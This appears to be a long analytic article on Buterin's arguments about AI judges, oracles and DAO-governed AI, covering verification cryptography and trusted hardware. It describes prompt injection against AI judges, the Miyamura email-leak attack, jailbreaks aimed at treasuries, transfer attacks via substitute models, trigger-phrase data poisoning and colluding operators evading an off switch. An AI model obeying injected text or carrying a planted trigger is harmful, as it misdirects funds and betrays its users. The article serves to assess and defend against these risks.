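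These rates probably overstate the danger to a contract that uses a leading model today. Gemma-3-4B is very small by current standards, and most injections failed against the newer models in Ghosh's trials. Attacks on a judge's standing instructions also worked much better than attacks through the material it was judging, which is normally all a claimant controls. Even so, a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can practice for free and needs to succeed only once.

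### The warning of September 2025

On 10 September 2025, OpenAI made it possible to connect ChatGPT, a closed model, to a wide range of other software. Eito Miyamura, founder of EdisonWatch, then showed that an attacker who knew only a person's email address could get ChatGPT to leak that person's private email. Buterin restated his position in a reply on 13 September, writing that this was also why "naive 'AI governance' is a bad idea". If an AI hands out funding, he wrote, people will put a jailbreak (text meant to make a model ignore its restrictions) plus "gimme all the money" wherever they can.

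Buterin drew his conclusion about an AI that controls a treasury from Miyamura's attack on a personal assistant. The inference is reasonable because both AIs read text from strangers and then act on it. A treasury's AI is more exposed, since it has to read applications from everyone who wants money. ChatGPT did ask for confirmation before acting, but Miyamura warned that people get tired of such requests and click "confirm" without thinking. This fatigue is also a problem for Buterin's two approvals.

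ForkLog reports two replies that would leave room for AI governance. One was that a smart contract can restrict what the AI can do. That would work for some jobs, and Ghosh's guard is an example. A contract can stop an AI from paying anyone more than 10,000 dollars, but it can't check whether a project that received 9,000 deserved it. The other reply came from Sreeram Kannan, who expected developers to solve jailbreaks fairly quickly. In Ghosh's trials a year later, most of the injections failed, which partly supports him, but one fraud still got past both models. FAR.AI had been more pessimistic in 2023. It put the chance that nobody would ever solve the problem at 35%, even with a fairly low bar for solving it, which was that attackers could no longer exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. That figure was a subjective guess, and it predates today's models.

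### How good are AI judges when nobody attacks them?

Human judges also make mistakes, so an AI should be compared with the people it would replace. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models to decide 259 disputed Polymarket markets that UMA's token holders had already settled. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before the human decision. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the token holders most often, in 232 cases (89.58%). The lowest agreement rate among the five models was 71.43%.

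The vote used to score a model can itself be wrong. One disputed market drew more than 200 million dollars in trading on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. The token holders decided on "No", which many traders thought unfair, and a model that said "Yes" would count as wrong in a study like this one. The score could also be too high, because the time limit was only an instruction and a model might have come across the result.

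AI oracles have a similar record on ordinary questions. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, an oracle that Chainlink Labs built on a single language model was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84% to 85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency. UMA's bot, OOTruthBot, was right about 90% of the time and cost roughly half a cent per question. At that price it makes sense to have an AI give the first answer, but less sense to make that answer final on a large political market, since about one in seven answers about politics would be wrong.

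AI models can't reliably predict which markets will be disputed, so it's hard to give an AI only the easy markets and leave the contentious ones to people. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes. The best model picked out the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mostly from later events and conflicting reports, so the right to appeal has to cover every market.

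None of these accuracy tests included an attacker, yet oracle manipulation cost decentralized finance (financial services that run on smart contracts) more than 400 million dollars in 2022, before AI oracles were an issue. An oracle with an open AI model would also allow a new attack that doesn't require tampering with its input. A trader could run the model early, find a question it gets wrong, and buy the side it will wrongly declare the winner.

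Appeals and small stakes can make such schemes unprofitable. Suppose, for illustration, that a dishonest freelancer on the earlier 1,000-dollar translation contract spends 20,000 dollars finding a passage that fools the AI judge 60% of the time. Each job then brings in 600 dollars on average, so the freelancer recovers the cost after 34 jobs. If clients appeal nine out of ten bad rulings to a reliable human jury, the average falls to 60 dollars and recovering the cost takes 334 jobs, by which time somebody would probably have noticed the pattern.

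This protection depends on the contract holding the money until the time for appeals has passed. A translation client can wait a few days, but some applications need an answer immediately. One of Buterin's examples is a stablecoin, a token designed to keep a steady value, that relies on an AI oracle. He warned that if someone found a way to attack the oracle, a huge amount of money could disappear in an instant. His argument is therefore much stronger for a single AI that controls large sums and whose decisions take effect immediately than for one that gives a first opinion on small claims.

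### Are AI judges dystopian?

The 2024 post explains why Buterin didn't simply dismiss AI judges as dystopian. He argued that society already relies on them, because the algorithms that rank social media posts affect which political views people see. The companies run these algorithms without outside accountability. He thought extending this practice was a bad idea, but he doubted that blockchain experiments would be the main cause if it happened.

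He also proposed a way to make the existing judges more accountable. A site could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its ranking model, with a proof that this model produced the rankings, and release the model itself perhaps a year later. Outsiders could then test it for bias. The release would give attackers little help because the site would be using a newer model by then.

This reply to the charge of dystopia is only partly convincing, since one unaccountable judge doesn't justify another. Buterin also recognizes a practical limit to the comparison. A centralized site has so little accountability that almost any check is an improvement, and it can correct a bad ranking the next day. A blockchain payment is normally final, so a report a year later that the judge was easy to fool would come too late for the people who had lost their money.

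### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the attack, based on the company's incident report. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool, through which the attackers learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they infected a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and the internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transactions.

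The AI tool was staff software at a centralized company and had none of Buterin's four roles. It didn't trade or bet, no customer used it to understand a transaction, no contract acted on its answers, and nobody had set up a mechanism to build it. It came closest to the interface role, because engineers used it to work with other systems, but those systems were Binance's own. The published account also doesn't describe an adversarial input. The attackers controlled an employee's computer, so the tool may simply have carried out commands that seemed to come from someone authorized to give them.

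In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) puts more of the blame on AI. (Vibe coding means describing a program and letting an AI write it.) But by Landymore's own account, the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a standard installer. An employee installing any other program could have made the same mistake. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the only new element was the use of the victim's AI. Segal said none of the other steps, which included the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, "required a model."

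The theft is therefore poor evidence for Buterin's argument about AI judges, but it supports his advice on wallets. A spending limit or a separate human approval works the same way whether an attacker has fooled the AI or taken over the account of the person who commands it. A better scam detector would help only if the attacker was trying to fool the AI.

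## Can cryptography protect such an AI, and can a blockchain be used to build one?

People have to trust an AI judge whose model is secret, but publishing the model gives attackers a copy to practice on. Cryptography seems to solve both problems by hiding the model and proving that it ran correctly. Buterin usually favors this kind of solution, but in 2024 he objected that the cryptography might require too much computation and that attackers can fool even a model they can't see.

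### Proving and hiding

A zero-knowledge proof reduces the need to trust the operator. The operator publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without revealing them. Each answer comes with a proof that the committed model produced it from the stated input, so the operator can't swap in a cheaper model or invent a verdict.

But the operator still has the model, and could search in private for an input that fools it or sell a copy to someone who will. Multi-party computation prevents this by splitting the model among several servers so that none of them has all of it. Suppose one weight is 7. One server holds 12 and another holds −5, and neither number alone reveals the weight. (Real systems draw these shares at random from a huge range.) To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the servers compute 36 and −15 without communicating,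 and these add up to the right answer, 21.

Other steps are harder. ReLU, a common one, turns negative numbers into zero. The server with −15 can't do this alone, because the true value is 21, so the servers have to exchange messages. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), this communication accounts for a large part of the overhead of multi-party computation. The secrecy also fails if enough servers collude, which Buterin said had happened repeatedly with blockchain bridges.

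Fully homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on data it can't read. The company Belfort uses it to run Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on encrypted prompts. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a maximum of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) for the prompt and 513 for the prompt and answer together, so most contract disputes wouldn't fit.

### What a proof costs

Buterin wrote in 2024 that a computer could check an Ethereum block in a few hundred milliseconds, but that proving the block correct could take hours. He was more hopeful about AI because most of its work is matrix multiplication, which is much easier to check than to do. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Someone who already has the answer can test it against a random vector with about three million multiplications, and a wrong answer will almost certainly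 fail. Proof systems for AI use related shortcuts.

Buterin put the overhead of proving at under 4 times for matrix multiplication and about 200 times for nonlinear steps such as ReLU. If a share s of the work is nonlinear, the total overhead is roughly 4(1 − s) + 200s. That is about 6 times when 1% of the work is nonlinear and about 14 times when 5% is, with nonlinear steps accounting for 10 of the 14.

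The largest model with a full proof by late 2026 was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Anthropic and several academic collaborators produced the proof with a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a way for users to check that nobody has substituted another model or tampered with the reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU compared with ordinary use of the model, and about 94 times under the heaviest load.

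*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the computations of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, at 41 to 50 times the cost of running it. A proof covering 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents in rented computing time. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) handled a 70-billion-parameter model by proving only a random sample of its parts. The table compares these systems with zkLLM, a leading system from 2024.

| System | Model size | Proving time | What one proof covers | Hides the weights? |
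|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds | 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use | About 9 seconds per request, in batches of 24 | By default, the single token that follows a 1,024-token text | Yes |
| Sable, by Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | A whole reply, 4,096 tokens with its prompt | No |
| *Seal, Then Sample*, by Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds | 5 of 163 blocks of the model | No |

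Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although part of the speedup comes from using a newer GPU and not hiding the weights. The measured overheads are still well above the 6 to 14 times in the illustration. Buterin's formula gives an overhead of 45 times only if 21% of the work is nonlinear. The formula also leaves out other sources of overhead, since Solberg's prover has to commit to every intermediate value and its overhead is measured against very fast ordinary inference. Buterin had suggested that lookups, which check a value against a precomputed table, might reduce the overhead of the nonlinear steps. Sable uses about 108 billion lookups in a single 4,096-token proof.

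For a 1,000-dollar dispute, a proof that costs a few cents is affordable. FlashProve's default of checking one token would be enough for a verdict of "pay" or "refuse", but the judge's instructions and the evidence must fit in 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words of English. The size of the proofs is a bigger obstacle. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, and Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about seven times larger. An Ethereum contract can't check anything that big directly. The usual remedy is a second, much smaller proof that the first one passed its check, but Solberg has built only parts of this. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the model, enough to leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs.

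Both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary inference involves rounding that varies with the hardware. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this a serious flaw because companies don't serve the whole-number version to their customers. It matters less for a smart contract, which can specify that version as its judge.

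Song's alternative leaves the original model unchanged and proves random samples of its work. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation and still pass. Song designed the system to catch companies that save money by secretly using a cheaper model, and explicitly doesn't guarantee that it will catch small changes to the output. An AI judge needs that guarantee, because changing one word of a verdict can redirect the whole payment. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method whose proofs take only 12 milliseconds to check, but they reveal the weights along a path through the network, so the method is poorly suited to a model that has to stay secret.

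### Trusted hardware

Protected chips avoid most of this overhead. The user sends an encrypted prompt to a protected machine, and only the program inside can read it. The hardware signs a certificate showing which program is running, and an auditor compares that with a fingerprint of the published code. Miller (2026) explains this process in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* and names NEAR AI, Phala and Venice as companies that sell such services. Song cites measurements on an Nvidia H100 in which the protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests at a time and by 15.4% with one. Even at 15.4%, a job takes only about 1.2 times as long, compared with 72 times for FlashProve.

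In exchange, users have to trust the chip maker's keys, its software, and its defenses against side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak secrets from a running chip. If attackers extracted a signing key, they could certify any verdict, and the contract would pay out on it.

Miller also reports that the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which uses only trusted hardware. Providers of that kind handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so it is surprising that one of the three was among them, though three is a tiny sample. The disconnection also doesn't show that anyone broke the chips, since a prompt can leak before it enters the protected machine.

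### Fooling a model nobody can see

A proof can confirm that the committed model accepted a bad translation, even if the freelancer tricked the model into accepting it. Reducing the computation needed for proofs therefore doesn't address Buterin's objection that attackers can fool a hidden model.

Such black-box attacks are possible because an input that fools one model often fools another. Buterin quotes a 2016 paper that found this can happen even when the models have different designs and training data, as long as they do the same task. An attacker can therefore train a substitute, find an input that fools it, and send that input to the hidden model. The problem persists in newer models, since the attacks on AI judges described earlier carried over between open language models more than half the time.

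Buterin proposes restricting who can query the model and how often, and keeping the training data secret. The earlier scam-detector example shows why he wants both. A limit of ten tries would cut the scammer's chance of success from 63% to 1%. But if the scammer has prepared the site on a substitute model, and sites that fool the substitute also fool the real model half the time, a single try has a 50% chance. Limiting queries therefore stops blind searching but does little against a good substitute, which secret training data makes harder to build.

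The limit also has to apply per person or device, because otherwise an attacker can open a thousand accounts. Buterin's example is Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to give each person one digital identity. One of its AI models turns a scan into a short code that is easy to compare, and another checks that the camera is pointed at a human. The models run only on images signed by Worldcoin's own camera, the Orb, so an attacker can't feed them millions of computer-generated eyes.

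The signature shows which camera took the picture, but an attacker can still change what the camera sees. Researchers have fooled face recognition with patches and jewelry worn on the face. Buterin hopes that a hidden model, few queries and signed inputs will together make attacks very difficult. That is plausible for the Orb, where every attempt requires someone to stand in front of a camera. Signatures are less useful for an AI judge, because a dishonest freelancer did write the translation and can provide a valid signature for it.

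### Secret data and poisoned data

Keeping the training data secret also makes false data harder to detect. Suppose a DAO trains an arbitrator on old disputes, and one contributor submits 200 invented cases in which an odd phrase always appears in the winning side's statement. The model may learn to favor whichever side uses the phrase, and accuracy tests on ordinary disputes won't reveal this because those disputes don't contain the phrase. Someone might notice the pattern if the data were public, but nobody can inspect the data while it's encrypted, and multi-party computation will process the false cases in the same way as the real ones.

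The DAO could require a proof about each contribution, such as proof that a known arbitration service had signed the case. This would keep out invented disputes but not biased selections of real ones. Buterin acknowledges that there may be no good way to let many people contribute data while preventing poisoning.

Proving the whole training run wouldn't solve this, since the proof would show only that the training used the submitted data correctly. It would also be far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network, and training a large language model takes a huge number of steps.

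Liang and colleagues instead prove how the finished model performs on a test. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the trainer can't prepare the model for them. The auditor learns the score but not the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to verify. The test could measure whether a model treats two groups differently or refuses dangerous requests, but it would miss the contributor's odd phrase unless the auditor happened to include it.

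This would usefully complement Buterin's cheaper proposal that social media sites release their ranking models after a year. Auditors could test for known kinds of bias without waiting a year, and the delayed release would still help people find problems that nobody had thought to test for. A site probably couldn't afford to prove every ranking at 2026 proving overheads, but it could prove a few that outsiders picked at random after the site had published them.

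### An AI that belongs to a DAO

If a DAO could do all this for one judge, it could also build an AI for general use, the role Buterin calls the objective. The DAO would decide who may contribute data, who may query the model and how often, and it could pay the contributors. Multi-party computation would keep everything encrypted, from the training data to the answers. The Block quotes Buterin as writing that such applications "have promise, both for functionality and for improving AI safety".

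One of his reasons is that people worried about bias or deception could rely on an AI that no company controls. But keeping the model secret makes bias harder to find, because users can't inspect it and the query limits that hinder attackers also hinder thorough testing. The DAO would need auditors with special access, or tests like those of Liang and colleagues, and its members would have to agree on what counts as bias.

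The other reason is safety. Buterin thinks a decentralized AI like this would have a natural off switch, because it runs only while the servers cooperate. He also thinks the DAO could refuse malicious queries. Suppose ten operators hold shares of the model and any seven can run it. If four refuse, the AI stops. But any seven who collude can rebuild the model and run a private copy that the other three can't stop. Raising the requirement to nine makes theft harder, but then any two operators can shut down the service and perhaps demand money to restart it.

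Refusing malicious queries conflicts with keeping queries private, because people can't tell which queries are malicious if they can't read them. A second AI could screen them inside the encrypted computation, but attackers could try to fool that AI too, and the DAO would have trouble noticing when they succeeded.

Many open networks wouldn't have the off switch, because it depends on nobody holding a complete copy of the model. Buterin notes that a project can use crypto to pay for better AI without encrypting everything, as Bittensor does. If the participants or the public can download the resulting model, a vote to shut the project down ends the payments but leaves every copy working. Openness has other benefits, such as letting more people look for flaws, but a project that gives everyone the weights loses the power to turn the model off.

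Paying for AI work creates a separate problem. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which the operator builds a model whose weights are partly zeros or follow a simple pattern. The model looks large and the proofs that it ran are valid, but running it takes much less computation than its size implies. A network that rewards people for running large models would therefore have to test what the models can do as well as check the proofs.

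In 2024 Buterin said that the team behind the NEAR blockchain had made decentralized private AI a core goal. Miller's account of NEAR AI in 2026 describes private inference on trusted hardware. Trusted hardware is a practical choice given the difference in overhead, and it protects users' prompts. But users depend on chip makers, and keeping prompts private doesn't give a DAO control over how the model was trained.

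Hyland-Wood and Johnson criticize the goal itself, calling the concept of a singleton "poorly defined" and saying that current technology is far from Buterin's vision. They have a point, because "decentralized" could describe the servers, the training or the votes on how to use the AI, and "trusted" could mean that the right model ran or that the model is fair. FlashProve can show that the right model ran even when one company owns it and makes every decision. A DAO might govern a model by vote and still have no proof of what its servers did. Buterin's description is clear enough to support his warning about relying on one AI, but it doesn't specify which of these properties a builder should provide first.

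### AI that helps to write the rules

In May 2026 Buterin argued that a safer way to use AI in making rules is to have it write code together with machine-checked proofs. For the translation contract, the AI might prove that the contract can never pay out more than the client deposited. A small, conventional program checks every step of the proof. If the AI makes a mistake or someone has tricked it, the check fails and nobody uses the code. The finished contract contains no AI, so a claimant has no model to fool.

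This works only for properties that someone can state exactly, such as "never pay out more than the deposit". "Pay if the translation is good" can't be stated that way, so machine-checked code can't replace the judge. People also have to check that the proof is about the right thing. FlashProve's developers proved key properties of their protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but Pogorelec reports that they still don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code by hand.

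By October 2026, there was also a warning that AI might weaken cryptography itself. Every proof in the table assumes that attackers can't compute certain things, such as a second model with the same fingerprint as the committed one. If an AI found such a model, a thief could present a valid-looking proof for a verdict the real judge never gave. A contract could let someone replace a broken proof system, but that person could also install one that accepts false proofs.
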